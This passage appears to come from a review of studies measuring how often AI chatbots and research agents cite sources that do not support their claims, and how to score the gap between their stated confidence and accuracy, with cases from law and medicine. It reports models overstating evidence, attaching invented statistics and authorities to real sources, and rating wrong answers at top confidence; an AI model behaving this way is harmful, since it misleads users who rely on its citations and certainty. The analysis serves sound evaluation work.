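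A judge also cannot tell from a brief how confident the model was, because the judge sees only the version the lawyer signed. The chatbot may have stated a point as settled law, or it may have written that a case "arguably" supports the point, and the lawyer may have deleted the word.

### Medical answers and biomedical papers

Researchers in medicine have measured more directly whether cited sources support a model's statements. Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program called SourceCheckup that splits a chatbot's answer to a medical question into separate statements and compares each one with the cited web pages. They used it to test seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Some of the models had no search function and produced dead links,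 so the top of that range includes fabricated sources as well as misapplied ones.

The result for GPT-4o with web search is more useful here, since a model that searches has real pages to cite. About 30% of the individual statements in its answers lacked support, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a particular sentence. For someone who intends to act on a whole answer, the more relevant figure is that nearly half of those answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

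*OpenBioRQ* instead measures errors per citation. It gave three AI agents, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, a collection of unsolved biomedical research questions and ten tools for searching scientific databases. Of the 4,863 citations the agents produced, only about 35 (0.7%) referred to a record that did not exist. A language model then read the title and abstract of each real paper and judged whether it supported the claim it was cited for. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, the model rated 15.9% as unsupportive, 46.7% as partially supportive and 37.4% as fully supportive. A second model, from a different company, put the unsupportive share at 10.6%.

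In one of these answers, an agent reported that an mRNA vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. That is roughly correct, and the agent named the right trial, but the reference number it gave belongs to an ophthalmology paper that never mentions vaccines. Anyone who opened the link would notice this at once, so the error is much less deceptive than a misrepresented court ruling on the right subject. The 15.9% figure includes both obvious and subtle mismatches but doesn't show how many there were of each.

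The overall rate also depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 3,342 of the 4,649 citations. Of those, 13.1% lacked support, compared with 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although the GLM-5.1 figure rests on only 97 citations. Weighting each model equally nearly doubles the average, to 30%. GLM-5.1 was also the first judge, so it could have favored its own citations. It evidently did not, although the second judge rated even more of them unsupported, at 64.9%.

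The 15.9% rate should be treated as provisional. No medical experts have checked the verdicts yet, and a small check by non-experts flagged fewer citations than the models had. The models also judged from abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers, but judging 149 citations again with the full text gave a similar rate, 16.1%.

In a less prominent but more alarming result from the same study, about 74% of some 360 citations in reference answers written by a language model did not support the claims they accompanied, although nearly all the cited papers exist. People who build such tests often use a language model to write the reference answers. Because of this result, the author did not use the answers as a source of correct citations. Doing so would have meant grading agents on whether they reproduced unsupported references.

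### Reports by research agents

A *deep research* system searches the web or a collection of papers and writes a long report with citations. Because the report combines many sources, its conclusions can be wrong even if every citation is correct. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls one version of this problem *smoothing*. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

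Of all these measurements, theirs comes closest to capturing a source misapplied with too much certainty, because it takes the strength of the wording into account. The procedure has several steps, all of which language models carry out:

1. One model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping any qualifications.
2. A "support agent" goes through the cited documents for passages that back each conclusion, and a "skeptic agent" goes through the same documents for passages that limit or contradict it.
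3. The passages are grouped by the aspect of the claim they concern, such as cost or accuracy, so that like is compared with like.
4. A judge scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim. The researchers treat 3 and above as material smoothing.

In one report, an agent concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than its main rival. It cited the paper on Emu3, a model that uses the favoured method. The paper reports that people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, which uses the rival method, but a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. A reader who checked the citation would find the supporting result, but would have to keep reading to find the one that weakens the conclusion.

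The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The largest set produced 63 to 65 reports and just over 400 conclusions per system. On that set, two GPT-5.6 models with web search did best, with 27% and 29% of their conclusions materially smoothed. The rate was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 5, both with web search. It was 55% and 61% for two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu, and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 5 were rare, so most of these conclusions had some basis in the sources but went further than the sources supported.

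Sometimes an agent combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report cited three techniques that can each make a model more efficient and concluded that using all of them would keep very large models fast. None of the evidence covered the combination, and the techniques can interfere with one another. Other agents left out the conditions under which a result held, or wrote as if an open question were settled. One report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on data that differ between institutions. According to the evidence, the method only reduces the problem, and performance still gets worse as the differences grow.

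These percentages are probably less precise than they look. Two people independently scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time, though they were almost always within one point of each other. Of the conclusions that the automatic judge scored 3 or above, one of the two people scored only 62% that high. The ranking of the systems is likely more reliable than the exact rates because the gap between the best and the worst is so wide.

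The rates also depend on how people run the agents. One of the GPT-5.6 models opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited in the largest set, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of 1,458. For the rest, they worked from the short extracts in the search results. When the researchers gave both models the full text of those documents and told them to match each claim to its evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for the GPT model and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet.

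Singha Roy and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies with similar findings. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of deep research systems, found many statements that the listed sources do not support, and one-sided answers to contested questions. *Cited but Not Verified*, by Onweller and colleagues, found that citations with working links and relevant topics often still failed a fact check.

### Where the errors enter a report

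Deep research systems usually divide the work among several agents. One searches and summarises, another turns the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes a little with each retelling. The researchers examined three leading open-source systems on 20 questions and measured what share of the sentences that needed a citation were supported by their cited sources (*citation recall*). Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%.

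Subtracting these numbers from 100 does not give the share of misapplied citations, because a sentence also fails if it has no citation or cites only one of the two sources it needs. To separate these failures, the researchers compared each faulty sentence with the material the orchestrator had received. If the material did not support the sentence, they called it a hallucination and attributed the error to the orchestrator. If it did, they checked whether the orchestrator had dropped the citations. If the orchestrator had made no mistake, they repeated the comparison for the agent that had supplied the material, and continued until they reached the agent that made the error or the original document.

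MS-Agent has less than half of AI-Q's citation recall but appears to hallucinate less. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, but only about 11% of those in MS-Agent's. Many of MS-Agent's errors were bookkeeping failures, such as citing the identification numbers of internal notes instead of the sources. Multiplying the hallucination shares by the share of sentences that failed suggests that very roughly 13% of AI-Q's sentences and 8% of MS-Agent's contain hallucinated content. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources that do not contain them.

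In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports originated with the orchestrator, but the agent that writes the notes made mistakes more often. When the researchers sampled each agent's own output, they found mistakes in 70.8% of the note-writer's sentences and 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the note-writer's mistakes never reached the final reports.

Agents made many more mistakes when they had to combine several documents. AI-Q's search agent made mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts it took from single documents, but in 62.0% of the sentences summarising all the results of a search. MS-Agent's summaries of single documents contained mistakes in 0.9% of sentences. Current systems can apparently report one source quite faithfully, but make more unsupported claims when they merge several. These verdicts also came from an automatic judge, which matched the human consensus on 76% of a sample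 of 50 sentences.

### Human authors as a baseline

Medical researchers have been counting misapplied citations in published articles for decades. In this literature, a "quotation" is any statement that cites a source, with or without quotation marks. Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined the existing studies and found that 25.4% of quotations in medical articles were inaccurate and 11.9% of all quotations were seriously inaccurate. Their larger 2025 update, which covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, put these rates at 16.9% and 8.0%. The two researchers found no significant improvement over time, so the lower figures do not mean that authors have become more careful.

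| Study | Denominator | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal questions, 202 per tool | A false answer, or a true one whose source does not support it | 17% to 33% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with search | Statements in medical answers | No support in the cited pages | About 30% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations to real papers | The paper does not support the claim | 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the judge |
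| Singha Roy and colleagues, largest set | Main conclusions of research reports | The conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence | 27% to 93% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | Missing, incomplete or unsupportive citation | 41% to 93% |
| Baethge and Jergas, human authors | Quotations in medical articles | Any inaccuracy; serious inaccuracy | 16.9%; 8.0% |

Most of these rates cannot be compared with one another. Westlaw's 33% is a share of questions, while GPT-4o's 30% is a share of statements. An answer usually contains several statements, so a tool that got 30% of its statements wrong would fail on far more than 30% of questions. The two rates that run up to 93% also measure different things, so Gemini's reports could have perfect citation recall and still consist largely of smoothed conclusions.

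*OpenBioRQ* is the closest match for the human figures because both count individual citations in biomedical writing. Citing a paper that does not support the claim at all would normally be a serious error, so the agents' 10.6% to 15.9% should be compared with the 8.0% for human authors, not the 16.9%. Even this comparison is loose. The human authors were writing finished articles on subjects they had studied, and most of those articles had been edited and reviewed, while the agents were answering questions that nobody has solved. Human readers checked the citations in the articles, while language models checked the agents' citations, mostly from abstracts. The agents may well be worse than published authors at citing real papers, but these figures do not suggest that they are many times worse.

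Law has no comparable figure to set against the tools' error rates. But Liu and colleagues' citation checker found several errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same task, summarising scientific texts. According to Singha Roy and colleagues, the study covered ten widely used models and about 4,900 summaries, and most of the models made broader generalisations than the original texts did. Model summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as human ones.

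The last figure, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If human writers overgeneralised in 10 summaries out of 100, their odds would be 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 35 summaries out of 100 for a model, which is three and a half times as many and still a large difference.

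## How is the gap between confidence and accuracy measured?

Counting misapplied citations shows how often a model is wrong, but not how sure it was. Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most tests of language models already supply both. Yet none of the nine recent technical reports and model cards they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives a calibration score.

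Suppose a chatbot answers 100 legal questions. It states a confidence of 0.95 for 60 answers and gets 42 of those right. For the other 40, it states 0.70 and gets 26 right. Its overall accuracy is 68%. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Five measures of the same hundred answers

The simplest measure is *mean overconfidence*, the average confidence minus the accuracy:

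mean overconfidence = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ = 0.85 − 0.68 = 0.17

The chatbot is overconfident by 17 percentage points on average, but opposite errors can cancel in an average. If all 40 of the less confident answers had been right, mean overconfidence would fall to 3 points, even though the chatbot would be 30 points underconfident on those answers and 25 points overconfident on the rest.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between accuracy and confidence in each. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by nₘ, the number of answers in bin m:

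ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ| = 0.60 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.17

The ECE of 0.17 matches the mean overconfidence only because the chatbot is overconfident in both bins. In the altered example, where all 40 less confident answers are right, ECE would be 0.27. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident chatbot could also score 0.17. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately.

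The choice of bins also affects the result. Putting all the answers in the altered example into one bin would cut its ECE from 0.27 to 0.03. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an eleventh bin for complete certainty. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses bins that each hold the same number of answers, so the same answers could score differently in the two studies.

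The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At a confidence of 0.95, the squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one. At 0.70, it is 0.09 and 0.49. The chatbot gave 42 right and 18 wrong answers at 0.95, and 26 right and 14 wrong answers at 0.70. Its squared errors add up to 25.55, or about 0.256 per answer, and almost two-thirds of that total comes from the 18 wrong answers at 0.95. The chatbot would have done slightly better, at 0.25 per answer, by stating 50% every time.

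Squaring the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) removes any incentive to exaggerate. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the chatbot states c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the chatbot states the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *proper scoring rule*, and some researchers use such rules as rewards in training.

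The Brier score is harder to interpret than ECE because it combines several things. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, poor calibration adds 0.0385. Resolution, the extent to which accuracy differs between confidence levels, subtracts only 0.0006. Uncertainty adds the remaining 0.2176, which is the accuracy times the error rate (0.68 × 0.32) and would be there even if the chatbot were perfectly calibrated.

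The low resolution means that the chatbot's confidence hardly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) measures this separation directly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win:

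AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie)

The 68 right and 32 wrong answers form 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 588 pairs, and 1,120 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (588 + 560) / 2,176, or about 0.53. Guessing would give 0.50. If a user threw out the 40 less confident answers, 70% of the rest would be right, compared with 68% of all the answers. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't measure whether the confidence levels are too high.

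The *high-confidence error rate* (HCER) counts the errors most likely to mislead. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, introduced it to test chatbots on Indian contract law:

HCER = (number of wrong answers with cᵢ ≥ τ) / N

Here τ is the threshold, which John and colleagues set at 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. At a threshold of 0.9, the example chatbot has an HCER of 18%. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to medical questions with a threshold of 0.8 and call the result the *unsafe confident error rate*.

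The table compares the example with two other imaginary chatbots that are also right 68% of the time.

| Measure | The example | States 0.68 every time | States 0.99 when right, 0.95 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overconfidence | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.256 | 0.218 | 0.289 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| HCER at 0.9 | 18% | 0% | 32% |

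The chatbot that always states 0.68 has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this case. The chatbot in the last column does worst on every measure except AUROC, yet a user who noticed the pattern could catch all of its errors.

### Why HCER is not a measure of calibration

HCER is the share of answers above the threshold multiplied by the error rate among them, which in the example is 60% × 30%. It can fall because a model is right more often or because it states high confidence less often, and HCER alone doesn't show which. For example, a model that is certain on all 100 questions and wrong on five has an HCER of 5%, the same as a model that is certain on only ten of the 100 and wrong on half of those.

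John and colleagues therefore describe HCER as a measure of risk. In their test, Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or higher for all 19 of its wrong verdicts, so its HCER equaled its error rate. A reader judging a confident answer needs the error rate among confident answers, which is 30% in the example.

Mistakes in marking the answers distort all of these measures. Meyer and colleagues found that the answer key of TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions, credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles. A model that correctly answered eight appeared to be confidently wrong. Correcting errors like this raised the measured accuracy of one model by four points and another by three. Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder than marking a trivia answer. The two AI judges in *OpenBioRQ* differed by about five points on how many citations lacked support, so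 the choice of judge alone would shift a measurement of overconfidence by that much.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. With only 60 answers at a stated confidence of 0.95, the observed accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58% to 80%.

### What does a single confidence figure cover?

A stated confidence of 0.85 could refer to the source, to the argument built on it or to the conclusion. For the argument to hold, the source must exist, the model must read it correctly, and it must apply to the case at hand:

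P(argument holds) = P(exists) × P(read correctly, given that it exists) × P(applies, given both)

With illustrative probabilities of 0.99 that a citation is real, 0.85 that it is then read correctly and 0.80 that it is then applied correctly, the probability that the argument holds is 0.67. Each step looks fairly safe, but together they fail a third of the time. Out of 100 such citations, about one would be fabricated, 15 would be misread and 17 would be misapplied. Using a database lookup to remove every fabricated citation would raise the probability for the rest only to 0.68.

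A conclusion may still be true when the argument for it fails, as when the hypothetical tenant's chatbot gave the right deadline but cited a case about noisy neighbours. If every argument that holds led to a true conclusion, and half of those that fail did too, about 84% of the conclusions would be true. A chatbot that stated 84% confidence would be perfectly calibrated about its conclusions, but a reader who applied that figure to the citations would greatly overestimate how often they support the conclusions.

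This ambiguity remains when the system being tested searches for documents. *NOVA* (2026), a study of stated confidence in retrieval-augmented generation, has the model state one confidence percentage per answer and compares it with whether the answer is correct. An answer can therefore count as a success even if the documents retrieved for it are irrelevant.

### Reading confidence from words

Most answers contain no percentage, so researchers also try to measure the confidence in phrases such as "fairly certain", which linguists call *epistemic markers*. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines a marker's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 of those answers were right, so the phrase has a confidence of about 65% for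 that model and those questions.

This definition ignores what the phrase means in ordinary English. If the answers a model marked "probably" were right 95% of the time, readers could learn to interpret the word that way, as long as the model used it consistently. The researchers tested that consistency with seven models and seven sets of questions, including CaseHOLD, which covers the holdings of American court cases, and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams.

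The markers worked reasonably well within a single set of questions, where values calculated from one group of questions predicted accuracy on others with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. When the researchers applied the values to a different set, the error rose to 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for the numbers the models stated when asked. The order of the markers also changed, with the correlation between a model's rankings on different sets averaging only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A user who had learned from trivia questions how often a chatbot is right when it says "quite sure" could not safely assume the same rate for case law. The more accurate models used markers more consistently, so today's models may do better than GPT-4o did.

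To measure how readers interpret hedged answers, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten people in each of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest probability that the wording seemed to express. In English, these ranges were 23 points wide on average, so the study represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of one number. If readers understood "fairly certain" as 75% to 90%, GPT-4o's 65% accuracy would clearly show overconfidence, but it would be compatible with a reading of 60% to 80%.

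Many confident sentences, such as those that begin "the court held", contain no explicit marker of confidence. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rate the tone of a whole answer from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with human annotators' ratings, which is good enough to compare systems but leaves room for error on any one answer.

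### Why words, numbers and probabilities disagree

The three signals disagree partly because the probability of a word depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions, then kept the answers fixed and changed only the preceding text. The words of an answer had an average probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether the probabilities or the stated confidence had the lower ECE. Changing how ECE was calculated made much less difference.

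Calibration also depends on the format of the question. In multiple-choice tests, Terranova and colleagues found that the probabilities models assigned to the letters A to D were better calibrated than their hedges or stated numbers. When the models wrote free text, the average word probability was less well calibrated than the hedges.

A model's stated confidence is also text it generates, and it need not follow the word probabilities closely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that word probabilities explained only about 5% to 8% of the variation in stated confidence. The link is weak partly because many models state nearly the same high number every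 time.

A model's stated confidence and its word probability could agree even if both were inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between whether the two rise and fall together, whether they are close in value, and whether they match the share of right answers. If the stated confidence were always 0.2 above the word probability, the two would rise and fall together perfectly but never be close in value, and both could still be far from the share of right answers.

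Small changes in how a researcher asks for a confidence rating can also affect the results. Meyer and colleagues asked two models to rate the same fixed answers again, using equivalent questions such as the probability that the answer was *incorrect*. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. HCER could therefore change even when the answers stayed the same. Researchers can also ask for the answer several times and treat agreement as confidence, but in 6 of the models' 17 errors, all three repetitions gave the same wrong answer.

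### Scoring each claim together with its citation

To measure how confidently models misapply sources, a study would need to score confidence and support for the same claim. It could work as follows:

1. Split each answer into claims that are short enough to be true or false as a whole, and record the source and pinpoint cited for each.
2. Ask the model for separate probabilities that the source says what the claim attributes to it, that the source applies to the case, and that the claim is true. Keep the original wording so that its confidence can be scored too.
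3. Have trained readers judge the same three points from the source and the facts of the case, without seeing the model's confidence.
4. Calculate the measures separately for reading, application and truth.

A single confidence figure for a whole answer would be too coarse. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with four claims, three of them correct. A user who sees only an overall confidence of 0.7 can't tell which claim to distrust. The problem grows with the length of the answer. If an answer relied on five independent citations, each with the 0.67 probability from the chain above, the chance that all five held would be about 14%.

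Abbasli and colleagues measure confidence in a way that is close to this design. They split responses into claims of at most 15 words, give each claim a confidence score and adjust the scores to match observed accuracy. However, they use general questions and do not check cited sources.

Meyer and colleagues also collected a confidence score for each claim in a small trial with five claims about each of 20 people. A second model, which could not see the scores, compared the claims with Wikipedia and labelled 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those labels by hand and found only five correct. The five false claims had an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the 83 supported ones. Because the researchers chose Wikipedia as the source, the trial measures whether the claims were true, not whether the model had cited something that supported them.

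Narayanan Venkit and colleagues come closest to measuring this gap for citations. For each answer they build two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, so a misapplied citation is marked in the first grid but not in the second. They rate confidence only for debate questions, and they rate the whole answer rather than each statement. They call an answer overconfident if it presents one side in the most confident tone, which doesn't test whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Hirsch and colleagues also check citations sentence by sentence, but they measure only support, not confidence.

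Adding a stated probability to every cited cell of those grids would combine the two approaches. If cᵢⱼ is the model's confidence that source j supports statement i, and sᵢⱼ is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the average of (cᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)² over all the citations is a Brier score for support. Application would need separate labels, because a passage can support a statement about a rule that no longer governs the case.

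The main obstacle is the amount of expert reading required. If one citation in ten fails, collecting 100 failures takes about 1,000 citations, and two experts would have to read each source to measure how often they disagree. An AI judge would take less expert time, but in the *DeepTRACE* check, its verdicts on whether sources supported claims correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts.

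## How overconfident are models on professional questions?

Studies of professional questions mostly compare a model's confidence with whether its final answer is correct, without checking whether a cited source supports that answer. They show how often a model is wrong when it sounds sure, regardless of the cause.

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer six sets of questions and state their confidence. They published their analysis plan beforehand, so they could not choose a method to suit the results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

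That nine-point gap combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. On science trivia, the models got 91% to 98% of the answers right, and ten of the eleven stated less confidence than their accuracy justified. Overconfidence appeared on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The models solved 59% of them on average, and GPT-4o solved 36% while stating 86% confidence.

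To vary only the difficulty, the researchers also asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability can be calculated from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% on average, when the real figure was about 10%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 81%, when the real figure was 92%. From the one-year to the 20-year margin, the real probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long observed this *hard-easy effect* in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

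How hard a question is depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of the same logic puzzles with 98% confidence, while OpenAI's o3 solved as many with 82% confidence. (The researchers counted only the 86 puzzles that every model answered in a usable form.) As models improve, a hard exam becomes easy, and a model that was badly overconfident on it may come to look well calibrated or even underconfident.

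Questions from professional practice may stay hard for longer than exam questions, which normally contain all the facts needed and have one right answer. A client's question may depend on a recent amendment, a fact the client left out, or a point that no court has decided.

### Sixty disputes under Indian contract law

In early 2026, John and colleagues gave 60 contract disputes to three chatbots through the interfaces that the Indian public uses. They tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 on its website, the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They based the disputes on established cases but removed names, dates and places so that the chatbots could not recognise a famous case. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

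| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| High-confidence error rate (HCER) | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Errors made at confidence 9 or 10 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Lowest possible error rate among answers rated 9 or 10 | 7% | 16% | 32% |

ChatGPT was the most confident of the three but had the lowest HCER because it made the fewest mistakes. It rated its confidence 9 or 10 on more than half of its wrong answers. It made only seven errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to more than four-fifths.

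The last row is calculated from the published figures on the assumption that every right verdict had a rating of 9 or 10, because John and colleagues do not report how many did. Even on that generous assumption, nearly a third of Meta AI's most confident verdicts were wrong.

The final ten disputes concern India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018. Before the amendment, judges could choose whether to order a party to carry out a contract. The amendment made such orders the normal remedy, with exceptions. ChatGPT got 70% of these ten disputes right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, compared with 92%, 80% and 72% on the other fifty. John and colleagues describe this as a steep drop, but each chatbot got only one more case right on the ten disputes about damages and contract terms, which the amendment does not affect. One of the ten amendment cases is also a control question about an older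 rule. The test is too small to show that recent changes in the law caused the extra errors.

Case 51 is the clearest example of a confident answer to an open question. The question was whether the amendment applies to contracts signed before it took effect. In 2022, the Supreme Court of India held in *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects* that it does not. The court recalled that judgment on review in late 2024, which left the point unsettled, and a correct answer had to acknowledge this. Meta AI missed the recall, treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10.

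An answer that relies on the 2022 judgment makes an application error, because the judgment decided the point but has since been recalled. John and colleagues also get this point wrong. Their discussion cites case 51 as an example of models misinterpreting "the prospective nature of recent amendments", but the view that the amendments are prospective is the position of the recalled judgment.

The instructions made overconfidence more likely by telling each chatbot to act as a "Senior Jurist" equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to provide a definitive verdict. In case 51, the demand for a definitive verdict conflicts with the marking scheme, which gives credit for admitting that the law is unsettled. John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have raised the ratings, so the HCERs apply to these chatbots under these instructions and may not hold for an ordinary question.

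Some of the ratings may also have had little to do with the disputes. After the last case, Meta AI wrote 30 more of its own, with verdicts, invented authorities and high confidence scores. It may have been continuing a pattern in which the confidence score was always high.

### Real articles on the wrong subject

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, July 2026) asked three free models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter, and explicitly let them answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure. The 120 questions covered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, each in English and Arabic. Limits on free use cut the planned 720 responses to 372, of which only 55 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rest came from the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

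When a question had a correct article, the models found it 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference, so the models had apparently learned the GDPR much better than the Saudi law.

Alrajeh counts 90 responses as fabrications, but uses the word for any wrong article, including one that exists, and does not separately count articles that don't exist. Alrajeh does report that the models kept to the Saudi law's own numbering and that their most common mistake was to be off by one. Models wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people about the use of their data, 12 times. Most of the 90 therefore appear to be misreadings, in which the article is real but deals with something else.

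Of these 90 wrong citations, 82 (91.1%) had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Those 82 made up 22% of all responses. Average confidence was 0.91 for wrong citations and 0.95 for correct responses, so a user could not filter out the wrong ones by confidence without losing most of the correct ones too.

Some deadlines, such as the 72 hours allowed for reporting a data breach, appear only in the regulations issued under the Saudi law. When asked which article of the law itself sets such a deadline, models still named an article in six of nine responses. A user who checked the deadline elsewhere would find it correct and might then trust the citation too.

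These results apply to free models answering from memory. A system that searched for the Saudi law could read the articles before citing them.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested how models' confidence changes when the right answer to a medical question is removed. They gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, then repeated the test with the right option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table gives confident errors, which are wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, as a share of all questions.

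| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Average confidence | Confident errors | Abstained, right option removed | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 25% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 50% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

The table leaves out the fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, because its published figures for the altered questions show more confident errors than errors.

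On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, a clear improvement on GPT-4o. When the right option was missing, GPT-5 picked a wrong one about four times out of five. Its average confidence fell by only 12 points, and its confident errors rose more than fivefold.

GPT-4o abstained twice as often as GPT-5, but about 69% of its wrong answers to the altered questions had a stated confidence of at least 0.8, compared with 23% of GPT-5's. Which model is safer depends on how a doctor uses the stated confidence. A doctor who ignored it would get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4o, while one who acted only on high-confidence answers would get fewer from GPT-5.

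The low abstention rates may exaggerate the problem. Removing an answer option takes no information away from the question, so a model that reached the right diagnosis but couldn't find it in the list might reasonably not choose "insufficient information". A "none of the above" option would have been a fairer test of whether the models could detect that the right answer was missing.

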